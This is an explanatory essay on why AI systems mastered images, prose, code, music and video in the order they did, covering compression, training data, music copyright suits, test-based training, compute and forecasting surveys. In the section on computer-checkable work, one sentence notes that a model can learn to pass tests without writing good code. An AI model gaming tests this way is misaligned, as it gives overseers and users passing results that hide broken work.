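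Ranking media by the amount of data in a typical work puts prose and code first, since both are text, followed by images, music and video. This matches the order in which usable work arrived, if fragments count. Anyone could have calculated this ranking in 2016. *Jukebox* (Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues, 2020), the paper describing OpenAI's early song generator, similarly compares a four-minute song, which has about 10 million values even in one channel, with a large image, which has about 3 million.

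These counts exaggerate the differences, because most of the values hardly matter. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but nobody would notice if one pixel of sky were slightly bluer. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) point out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that most of the bits in a digital image encode details people can't perceive.

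Their method, latent diffusion, removes much of this detail before the step that takes the most computation. One network, the encoder, compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the picture from the grid. Developers train the two together until the rebuilt picture looks like the original. They then train a diffusion model on the small grids instead of the pictures. To make a new picture, the program generates a grid and then runs the decoder once. Stable Diffusion, which grew out of this work, represents a 512 by 512 image as a 64 by 64 grid with four values at each point, for a total of 16,384 values, 48 times fewer than in the original.

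Rombach and colleagues also tested the effect of size in something close to a controlled experiment. They trained versions of their model that shrank each side of the picture by a factor of 1 (no compression), 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, with the same number of parameters and training steps. The model learned slowly with little or no compression and lost too much detail at a factor of 32. Factors from 4 to 16 worked best. Because the pictures and the task stayed the same, this is good evidence that image generation is easier when the model has fewer values to produce.

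Instead of using latent diffusion, DALL-E 2 first made a picture of only 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 values, and then used two more networks to enlarge it. Both programs did their main work on fewer than 20,000 values.

Sound needed its own kind of compression, the neural audio codec. MusicLM, a Google system (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, 2023), uses a codec that divides each second of sound into 50 slices of 480 values. An encoder summarizes each slice as a list of numbers, and the codec finds the closest match in a table of 1,024 typical lists. It records that entry's number, subtracts the entry from the list, and looks up the remainder in a second table, continuing through 12 tables. The 480 values in each slice become 12 entry numbers, or tokens, so three minutes of single-channel sound come to 108,000 tokens. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (2022) describes the same procedure,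 called residual vector quantization. According to *SNAC* (Siuzdak, Grötschla and Lanzendörfer, 2024), such codecs made it feasible to generate audio with the methods of language models.

Video compressors shrink time as well as space, because each frame is usually much like the one before. HunyuanVideo, an open model that the Chinese company Tencent released in December 2024, shrinks height and width eightfold and time fourfold, and keeps 16 values at each remaining point. It would compress the ten-second clip in the table to about 31 million values. That is also 48 times fewer than in the original, but still about 1,900 times as many as in Stable Diffusion's compressed image.

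### Material to learn from

To draw on request, a program needs pictures to learn from and words that describe them. The web supplied both, because people who build websites often attach short descriptions to their images for blind readers and search engines. Rombach and colleagues trained their text-to-image model on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million such pairs. A program can learn to write prose from text alone, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. Code often comes with comments explaining what it does, and OpenAI collected 159 gigabytes of Python from public GitHub projects to train Codex.

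Music had nothing comparable. Agostinelli and colleagues called the shortage of described audio a "stark contrast with the image domain". To test MusicLM, they had ten professional musicians write descriptions of about 5,500 ten-second clips, about 15 hours in all. They also explained that descriptions of music are less useful because a few words rarely specify a melody or the sound of a voice, and a caption for a whole song isn't matched to particular parts of it.

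Recordings were plentiful. Google trained MusicLM on 280,000 hours of music, which its codec would turn into about 600 billion tokens, twice as many as GPT-3 was trained on. A token of sound carries far less meaning than a token of text, but a shortage of recordings can't have held Google back.

Google also avoided the need for captions on most of this music. An earlier Google model, MuLan, converts recordings and descriptions into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to a recording and a description that fits it. MusicLM learned to produce music that matched the list for each recording in its training data. When a user types a request, MusicLM uses the list for those words instead. MuLan still needed some music paired with text, but the text only had to match the music loosely. OpenAI dealt with a similar shortage of captions for video by having a model write them for Sora's training clips.

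### Fear of the record labels

A company that had recordings still needed permission to use them. Around the time Getty Images announced its suit against Stability AI in January 2023, the research group Water & Music interviewed the founders of seven music AI companies. *Why music AI companies are not flirting with copyright infringement* reports that none had released a model trained on large amounts of unlicensed music. Image and text companies had done so freely, but in music it was "essentially a death knell" for a startup. The founders remembered what the record labels had done to Napster, the file-sharing service.

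The companies also had motives besides fear. Many founders were musicians who objected to taking other people's work, and some wanted data that no competitor had. All seven interviews were with cautious companies, so they are weak evidence about incautious ones.

Suno was one of the incautious companies. The largest labels sued it and Udio in June 2024, as RIAA's *Copyright Infringement Cases Against AI Music Services Seek to Stop Unlicensed Use* (2024) announced. In its reply that August, Suno said its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. Antonio Rodriguez, an early investor, had told Rolling Stone that he probably wouldn't have invested if Suno had started out with label deals, because he thought it needed to build the product without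 such constraints.

The lawsuits came six months after Suno opened its website, so they can't have delayed the first usable songs. Fear of being sued could have, but probably by less than a year for companies that already had the technology. Anyone could download Jukebox in 2020, but it took hours to make a minute of music. MusicLM, in January 2023, is the first system that looks close to good enough, and Suno opened eleven months later. Fear may also have discouraged research that would have produced the technology sooner, but nobody can measure that effect. Academic researchers still lacked public training data in 2026, according to *Muse* (2026), which describes a song generator trained on 116,000 songs made by Suno's program.

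Singing was probably held back more than instrumental music. In 2023 Meta and Stability AI both released generators trained on licensed music, and neither produced songs with lyrics. Singing is also technically harder. Dhariwal and colleagues noted that recordings mix the voice with the instruments, so a program has to learn which sounds belong to the words. Suno apparently looked for a way around this. The Next Web's *A hack just showed how Suno’s AI music was really built* reports that leaked code searched YouTube for unaccompanied versions of songs to capture clean vocals.

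Music might have come after video if every company had waited for permission to train on copyrighted work. Warner settled with Udio in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025). Warner also settled with Suno that year, and Suno agreed to replace its model with one built on licensed music. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026) reported the launch of the new models, v6, in September 2026, 16 months after Veo 3 produced video with sound.

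Even the new models are in dispute. Universal and Sony sued again that month, arguing that Suno had found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026). Suno's defense is fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a license. The court may not decide that question before the second half of 2027, since the motions that could settle it are due in June 2027 (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026). In Germany, Suno has already lost to GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters (Green, *Humans 1, AI 0*, 2026).

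### Keeping a long work consistent

Jukebox shows why length is difficult. Its main network could take in 8,192 codes at once, about 24 seconds of music. Dhariwal and colleagues found that the harmonies stayed coherent over that span. But in many songs the second chorus comes a minute or so after the first. By then the first was no longer in the network's input, so Jukebox's choruses never repeated.

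Longer inputs take more computing because the standard design, the transformer, compares each token with all earlier ones. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 such pairs, while a 100,000-word novel (roughly 130,000 tokens) has more than 8 billion. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, which is plenty for a poem but only a few pages of a novel.

MusicLM reduces the problem by working from coarse to fine. It first produces a rough plan of the music at 25 tokens per second of audio, then fills in the sound at 600. Agostinelli and colleagues trained the planning stage on 30-second extracts but the finest stage on 3-second extracts, because a program can make a cymbal sound right without processing the whole tune.

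By February 2024 Google had a language model, Gemini 1.5, that could take in a million tokens, enough for several novels. So input size can't be the main reason there is still no clear case of a machine-written bestseller. Long works remain difficult partly because they can contradict themselves in many more ways. A novel of 40 chapters has 780 pairs of chapters that could be inconsistent about who knows what. Models also have fewer examples of plots to learn from, since a million novels contain about 100 billion examples of which word comes next but only a million of how to construct a plot. And people who rate a model's work can compare two poems in a minute but need days to compare two novels.

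Film has a similar problem. When Sora opened to the public, its longest clips ran 20 seconds, and a 90-minute feature is 270 times as long. Few shots in a film last 20 seconds, so the harder part is keeping the faces, rooms and story consistent across a thousand or more shots.

Machines mastered short works before long ones in every medium, as one would expect, because anyone who can write a good novel can also write a good page. The length of the code they can handle is more surprising. At ten tokens a line, the program that Jarred Sumner and Claude moved to Rust in 2026 is about 5 million tokens long, as long as 40 novels.

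### Work that a computer can check

A program can be tested by running it. If its task is to sort a list, another program can give it a hundred lists and check the answers in a fraction of a second. Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on such tests to train AI models. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, that September, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published details of a similar method in January 2025.

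The model attempts the same problem many times, say 16. A computer runs each attempt against the tests and gives it a score *r* of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes each attempt more or less probable according to how far its score is from the group's average:

adjustment = *r* − average *r*

If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so each success gets an adjustment of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. (DeepSeek's version, GRPO, also divides by the spread of the scores.) If all the attempts pass or all fail, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems have to be ones it solves only some of the time. Nobody has to read the code, and developers can repeat the process millions of times.

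Tests are also useful after training. A model working on a large program can test it, find what it has broken and try again, so an early mistake need not ruin later work. A novelist has no similar test for whether chapter 30 contradicts chapter 4.

The timing of the gains in coding fits this explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic reported 49 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and 77 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 eleven months later. Companies also improved their models in other ways, so training on tests doesn't account for all of this gain. A model can also learn to pass tests without writing good code, which helps explain why METR's reviewers rejected so many changes that had passed.

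Only people, or programs that imitate their opinions, can score prose and music. Dhariwal and colleagues thought average ratings of their songs would be "not very meaningful", because everyone experiences music differently. Researchers have kept trying to automate the judgment, including through a conference competition, *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2026). *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) lists GRPO among the methods that developers used to refine two of that year's music systems. GRPO can therefore work without tests, but it still needs a score from another source. A model of listeners' taste could supply it, though the score would reflect their disagreements. General readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment agreed with one another barely more than they would by chance, and a model can't learn much from a score based on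 such judgments.

### Money and release dates

Image models took less computing to train than the leading music and text models, so higher spending does not explain why images came early. According to Rombach and colleagues, training the most powerful image diffusion models of 2021 often took between 150 and 1,000 days of work by a single V100, a common graphics processor of the time. OpenAI used about 21,500 V100-days for Jukebox's main network, including the extra training on lyrics. A widely quoted estimate for GPT-3 is 355 V100-years, or about 130,000 V100-days.

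The comparison is rough, since those image models generated objects from fixed categories rather than following written requests. But it shows that a model with a small output can still take a lot of computing to train. A page of prose has far fewer values than a picture, yet training GPT-3 took more than a hundred times as much computing as training the image models. Much of what a language model has to learn is about the world the words describe.

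Investment probably mattered more for code after 2022. AI companies employ many programmers, so a better coding model speeds up their own work as well as bringing in customers, while a better songwriting model only brings in customers.

Companies also decided when the public could use their systems. OpenAI took almost six months after announcing DALL-E 2 to drop its waiting list, and Google took less than four to open MusicLM to people who signed up. The full GPT-2, Sora and Copilot took between nine months and a year to reach the public. These delays could easily have changed the order of images, short prose and small programs, which became available as finished work within about eight months of one another. They are less likely to have changed the places of music and video, which came later and further apart.

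### Too many causes for five media

With this many causes, a writer could explain almost any order. If video had come first, the writer might have credited the amount of video on YouTube, and if music had come first, Lovelace's point about the rules of harmony would look like a correct prediction.

Five media can be mastered in 120 different orders. Ranking them by size leaves prose and code tied, so size is consistent with two of those orders and would match a random order one time in 60. But the actual order depends on the threshold for mastery. Comparing five causes, each allowing one such tie, with five ways of defining the order gives 25 chances to find a match. The probability of at least one match by luck could be as high as 42 percent, so the exact match between size and the order of first usable fragments is weak evidence.

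The causes also overlap. Video has the most values, needs the most computing and has poor captions, so its late arrival supports all three explanations equally.

A better test is whether each cause also explains cases outside the original list. If size explains the order, machines should have written music as notes well before they produced it as sound, because a score has thousands of symbols and a recording has millions of values. EMI's mazurka did fool music professors decades before Suno opened, and Dhariwal and colleagues gave size as the reason that working with notes is easier. If the hard part of music were its emotional depth, as Hofstadter once thought, scores should have been about as difficult as recordings, since the composer's work is already in the score.

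Output size also fails to predict other parts of the order. By size, prose should have come before images, but images were the first finished work that anyone could request. Release decisions could explain this, but adding that exception afterward doesn't make the prediction successful. Adding sound to video should also have been easy, because ten seconds of stereo sound would increase the number of values in the clip by only 0.06 percent. Yet Sora opened to the public without sound, and Veo 3 added it five months later.

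If automatic checking drives progress, machines should improve quickly wherever a computer can mark the work, even work that people find extremely difficult. Mathematics fits this prediction, though it was not one of the five media. Computers can check a numerical answer or a proof in Lean, and machines matched the best Putnam entrants more than 20 years ahead of the 2016 forecast. But checking explains little about what happened before 2024. No computer can mark a picture right or wrong, yet machines could make pictures before they could write complete programs.

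Comparing novels with songs is the best way to separate the effect of size from the other causes. At MusicLM's rate, a song of three and a half minutes is about 126,000 tokens long, almost the same as a novel. A song made largely by Suno has topped South Korea's main chart, while no machine-written novel is known to have become a bestseller. Most of a song's tokens describe the texture of the sound, and its rough plan takes only about 5,000. In a novel, almost any sentence can affect the plot, and no test can identify a sentence that spoils it.

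## Have forecasters done better since 2020, and what would help?

AI Impacts and its collaborators asked new groups of researchers the 2016 survey's questions in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those dates, so comparing the answers shows how much a visible success changed researchers' expectations.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew 738 responses, a response rate of 17 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which drew 2,778 responses. For that survey, the researchers wrote to authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, and offered each $50. About 250 people considered each milestone, up from a few dozen in 2016, so chance affects the results much less.

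Forecasters' combined answers in 2023 gave at least a 50 percent chance that by 2028 a machine could produce a song that experienced listeners couldn't distinguish from a new one by a popular musician such as Taylor Swift.

The table compares the creative milestones. Its dates are median answers listed in Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly*. The fourth column shows how much the average predicted wait shrank between 2022 and 2023 among researchers who gave dates, after Grace and colleagues excluded the most extreme answers.

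| Task | Median date, 2016 | Median date, 2022 | Drop in wait by 2023 (years) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2.5 | Feasible since 2021 |
| High-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 1.2 | Probably feasible since 2023 |
| Song that passes for a named artist's | 2026 | 2027 | 2.4 | Untested on fans |
| Top 40 song | 2026 | 2029 | 2.6 | Probably feasible since mid-2026 |
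| Video of a scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2027 | 1.9 | Probably feasible |
| New York Times bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | 6.1 | Unclear |

The surveys were about 1.2 years apart, so if the predicted wait for a task fell by 1.2 years, the predicted date did not change. Researchers predicted no earlier date for the essay in the second survey, although ChatGPT had been writing essays for almost a year by then. Only the bestseller and the video task had drops in predicted wait that were statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The forecast for the bestseller changed the most, and The Decoder reported that the combined forecast for it moved from about 2038 to about 2030.

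The 2022 forecasts for the essay and the hit song now look worse than the 2016 ones. The 2022 group expected the essay about two years after a model could probably write it, and the hit song about three years after "The Adult I Dreamed Of". We can't yet tell whether the 2028 forecast for the imitation song is right or too late, because nobody seems to have tested such a song on the singer's fans. It is also too early to judge the 2030 forecast for the bestseller.

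By Alexander's count, machines had met nine of the 32 milestones within about a year of the 2022 survey, all of them before the group's median dates. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10 percent chance of arriving that early. Machines had met some of the milestones before the survey. The program Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the median researcher in 2022 did not expect a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027.

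Part of this error comes from the method. Researchers estimated how many years remained, so a combined forecast could never be earlier than the survey, even for a task machines could already do. But researchers could have answered zero, and few did. They did no better on tasks that machines were about to master. Alexander's judges ruled that ChatGPT met five more milestones within four months of the survey, and the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

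Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a wait that sounds reasonable, perhaps three years for an easy task and ten for a harder one, whatever year it is. If everyone did this, forecast dates would have slipped by six years between 2016 and 2022. The median slip was three years, so researchers seem to have combined this habit with some real updating. Because the same habit would make a person's forecasts look good in 2016 and bad in 2022, the 2016 group's success with the essay is less impressive, especially since only the researchers who gave dates had it right. Those who gave probabilities implied the mid-2030s.

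In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that forecast dates had moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016. Mathematics is an exception. The median date for matching the best Putnam entrants moved from 2051 to 2027, and machines matched them in December 2025.

Researchers ranked the creative tasks in nearly the same order in 2023 as in 2016. In 2023 they put Python first, followed by the essay, the imitation song, the video task, the hit song and the bestseller. The only difference is that in 2016 the hit song came before the video task.

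Grace and colleagues added seven milestones to their list in 2023, including wiring a house and building a website that takes payments. Anyone could use several image generators by then, but none of the new milestones involved making a picture, so the list still had no forecast for the medium that had surprised people most.

The 2023 survey gives some evidence about creative work as a whole. Researchers named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable. Grace and colleagues sorted 91 answers under computing and mathematics and 39 under arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, the fifth most common category. Respondents had just answered a question about automating AI research, which may have made them think of computing jobs. Still, few seem to have thought of artists as the last people machines would replace.

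### A bet about pictures

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts a bet Alexander made with a reader called Vitor in June 2022. DALL-E 2 was new and bad at composition, often drawing the right objects in the wrong arrangement. Alexander guessed that a few months of research would fix this. Vitor thought the program lacked any internal model of the world and called the problem "AI-complete", meaning it would take something like full human-level intelligence to solve.

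They agreed on five requests:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, the best image generator available would make ten pictures for each of the five requests. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three requests, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would judge any dispute. Robots could stand in for people, because some generators then refused to draw humans.

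DALL-E 2 scored zero when they made the bet. In September 2022 Alexander tried Google's Imagen, counted three successes and announced that he had won. Readers objected that the pictures weren't quite right. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labeling company Surge, had his staff examine them. The staff accepted only the cat picture. They found, among other faults, that the llama's bell looked more like a globe and the basketball was more orange than red, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

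Chen's team judged again in January 2024 and gave DALL-E 3 two out of five. Traders on prediction markets had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62 percent, and some were furious. In December 2024 Alexander counted three correct for a newer version of Imagen, which would have settled the bet six months early, but no independent judge confirmed it. On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT's image generator got all five right on the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

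The terms were lenient because the machine could fail nine times out of ten. A generator that drew a scene correctly 7 percent of the time would have a slightly better than even chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten. Alexander also needed the bet's three-year deadline to win, because his original guess of a few months was wrong by at least two years.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, disputed Alexander's conclusion in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, arguing that success on some prompts doesn't show mastery of composition in general. Alexander's own post supports this, since the winning program failed a harder request that combined a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven with a key. But Vitor had accepted the five requests as a test of a problem he thought would need a wholly new kind of AI, and an image generator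 passed the test without human-level intelligence.

### How other forecasters did

Most scored forecasts since 2020 concern general ability, and the only creative medium they cover well is code.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews the answers of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, who had predicted at about the start of the year how it would end. Their median forecasts for tests of ability were mostly close:

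| Subject | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (code) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Forecasters slightly overestimated how well machines would do at coding. Their largest error was about money, and Epoch AI suggests that an out-of-date starting figure explains only part of it. None of the questions covered pictures, prose, music or video.

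The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the eighth round, asked them in April and May about METR's measure of programming ability. It tracks the longest software tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The record was then an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

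The panel also considered whether AI would make people better or worse at thinking creatively, but panelists' views on that don't show when they expected a machine to write a good novel.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has made useful predictions about AI, though weaker ones than on other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis that compared the site's forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, with a simple formula that uses only how often such events have happened before. The site outscored the formula by 1.25 across all the questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. The AI questions may have been harder, which could explain the smaller margin, and the analysis doesn't separate creative tasks from the rest.

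In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress in general capability. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

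This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's finding that forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate, but the two reviews covered different groups and periods. Half of Epoch AI's forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and Todd's period includes most of 2026. Expecting fast progress can't be the whole explanation, because the people in Epoch AI's group who expected such machines after 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as the rest. Neither review shows whether anyone could have ranked songs and films correctly.

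### Six working rules

These failures and successes suggest some rules for anyone forecasting a creative task.

1. State the threshold, along with the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the judge. Alexander could honestly believe he had won after three months, and only an outside judge settled the matter. "Good enough to reach the US Top 40" names no judge at all.
2. Ask about every medium. A forecast for essays can't be stretched to cover pictures, and three surveys of AI researchers in seven years left pictures out.
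3. Ask about capability, sales and jobs separately. Epoch AI's forecasters were within a point on a mathematics test and wrong by nearly half on revenue.
4. Avoid milestones that someone can block by changing a rule. Epoch AI's forecasters gave a 40 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025 and nobody could score the answer. Charts that bar generated songs cause the same trouble. A blind test that the forecaster can arrange is safer.
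5. Ask about data, checking and errors before asking how gifted a person would have to be. Are there many recorded examples? Can a computer mark the result? What does a failed attempt cost?
6. Give a range, and let it begin at zero years. Someone who has to put a probability on "a lab can already do this" is less likely to predict poker for 2027.

Following the second rule used to mean paying a team of good forecasters thousands of dollars and waiting weeks, but AI may now make it cheap. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. The Forecasting Research Institute reaches a similar conclusion for its own test in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Metaculus's professionals were still ahead in summer 2026, but Wilson (2026),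 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts their lead over a team of the ten best programs at 0.26 points per question, far too small to rule out luck.

A program could therefore give forecasts for hundreds of separately worded creative milestones in an afternoon, though they might not be accurate. Alexander thinks the main task now is to learn how performance declines on less traditional questions. Questions about milestones that are years away and open to dispute belong in that group.

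### Applying the rules in 2019

Suppose a forecaster had followed these rules at the end of 2019. She would have known about GPT-2, MuseNet and the invented faces on This Person Does Not Exist. She could have read the 2016 survey, but not the results of the 2019 one, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2022. GPT-3 and Copilot did not exist yet. Her answers to the fifth rule might have looked like this:

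| Task | Recorded examples | Way to check | Cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture on request | Very many, often with descriptions | A glance | Almost nothing |
| Short prose | Very many | A minute's reading | Small |
| Fragment of code | Many, on public websites | Run it | Small if tested |
| Song | Many recordings, few descriptions | A few minutes' listening | Small |
| Short video | Many clips, poor descriptions | A few seconds' viewing | Small |
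| Novel | Many sentences, far fewer plots | Days of reading | Large |
| Folding laundry | Few records of what hands do | A glance | Small |
| Driving | Many hours of road video | Simulation and road tests | Possibly a death |

She would have put pictures, short prose and fragments of code in an early group, songs and short videos in a middle one, and novels, laundry and driving in a late one. That is a good forecast because it puts most of the creative tasks ahead of housework, even if code isn't counted as creative. She would also have separated short texts from bestsellers and included pictures, which the researchers' surveys left out.

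Her dates would have been much weaker. GPT-2 already wrote reasonable passages about half the time on familiar subjects, so she could have given short prose an even chance by 2022 or 2023. For pictures, she knew that machines could generate convincing faces, but not from a description, and the rules gave her no way to choose between 2022 and 2027 on that basis. A range that reflected her uncertainty might have run from 2021 to 2032, which includes the true date along with many others.

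The rules also don't settle whether songs or short videos would come first. Music had the more hostile copyright owners, and a video clip takes less time to check, so she might well have put video first. She would have needed to count the values in each file to get the order right, and output size predicts the order of other tasks only some of the time. She would also have been partly wrong about driving, because Waymo's driverless taxis opened to the public before either Copilot or DALL-E 2 did.

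The rules fit the video game Angry Birds less well. Players knock down towers with a catapult, and a program can play as many rounds as it likes, get a score for every attempt, and fail without doing harm. Under the rules, machines should therefore have mastered it very early. The researchers in 2022 also expected it to be the first milestone reached, but Alexander found that machines still hadn't mastered it after ChatGPT had passed several tasks the researchers considered much harder. Perhaps few well-funded labs tried. If so, the task could have been feasible in the survey's sense all along, but a forecaster who wants to predict when machines will actually do it also has to consider who is working on it.

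More generally, people who know the outcome can easily choose rules that fit it, which is a reason to be careful. A forecaster in 2019 could have chosen other sensible questions, such as whether a task needs common sense or a model of the physical world. Vitor was still reasoning that way in June 2022, after seeing DALL-E 2, and nothing known in 2019 would have shown that he was wrong. The 2019 exercise shows that the rules needed no later facts, but that is weaker support for them than correct predictions made in advance.

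### A live question: the prize-winning novel

A fairer test is a milestone that no AI has clearly reached, and Marcus has a bet on one. According to a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, the bet is whether, before 2028, AI will write a Pulitzer-caliber book or an Oscar-caliber screenplay, or make a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery.

One strength of the terms, as the commenter gives them, is that the book only has to be of prize caliber, so no prize committee can block the outcome by refusing to consider a machine. But "caliber" leaves most of the decision to whoever judges the book. And because the three parts are joined by "or", a discovery in chemistry could settle the bet without showing whether machines can write fiction.

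A narrower question would cover only the novel. A lab gives its system one page of instructions and receives a novel of at least 60,000 words. The system may write and discard any number of drafts, but no person may choose among them or edit the result. Seven experienced prize judges then read the novel alongside three manuscripts that publishers are about to enter for a major prize. Each judge picks the two best without knowing which one the system wrote. The system passes if at least four judges pick its novel.

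If all four books were equally good, each would have an even chance of passing, so the standard is to match a typical serious entry. The result of a single trial would depend heavily on luck, so a careful organizer would repeat it with several novels. Forecasters would need to predict separately whether the book would win a real prize, sell well or cost novelists their income.

Applying the fifth rule to novels gives mixed results. There are reasons to expect machines to master novels later than songs, because there are few plots to learn from, human checks are slow, and one foolish plot turn can badly damage a novel. But a program could at least check for some errors, such as a character who dies in chapter 10 and speaks in chapter 30.

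However, trained writers preferred a fine-tuned model's passages to those of other trained writers, although the passages were at most 450 words long. The trained writers also agreed fairly well with one another about quality, so a developer could learn something from their judgments. Current models can handle programs of half a million lines, so length alone doesn't stop them.

The 2023 survey's forecast of about 2030 for a bestseller is a reasonable starting point. The date for the blind test could be later, because winning over a prize jury is probably harder than making the bestseller list, or earlier, because forecasters have recently predicted dates that were too late. A defensible range would be a 10 percent chance that a leading lab could already pass the test, 25 percent by the end of 2027, 50 percent by the end of 2029 and 90 percent by 2040. These numbers are judgments, and the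 rules mainly keep the range from being narrower. The most useful new evidence would be a blind test of stories of about 10,000 words. If trained writers preferred the machine's stories at that length, the 50 percent date should be at least a year earlier.

When machines can make a feature film depends heavily on how much human help the forecast allows. In 2025, PJ Accetturo got 15 usable clips from 300 to 400 attempts for about $2,000. At that rate, a film with 1,000 shots would take 20,000 to 27,000 attempts and cost around $130,000. Keeping the actors' faces and the rooms consistent would raise the cost, but a patient director who wrote the script, chose the shots and edited them could probably make a watchable film this way now. A film made from a single written request, with no one to discard the bad shots, needs a sound plot as well as consistent pictures, and should probably come after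 the novel.
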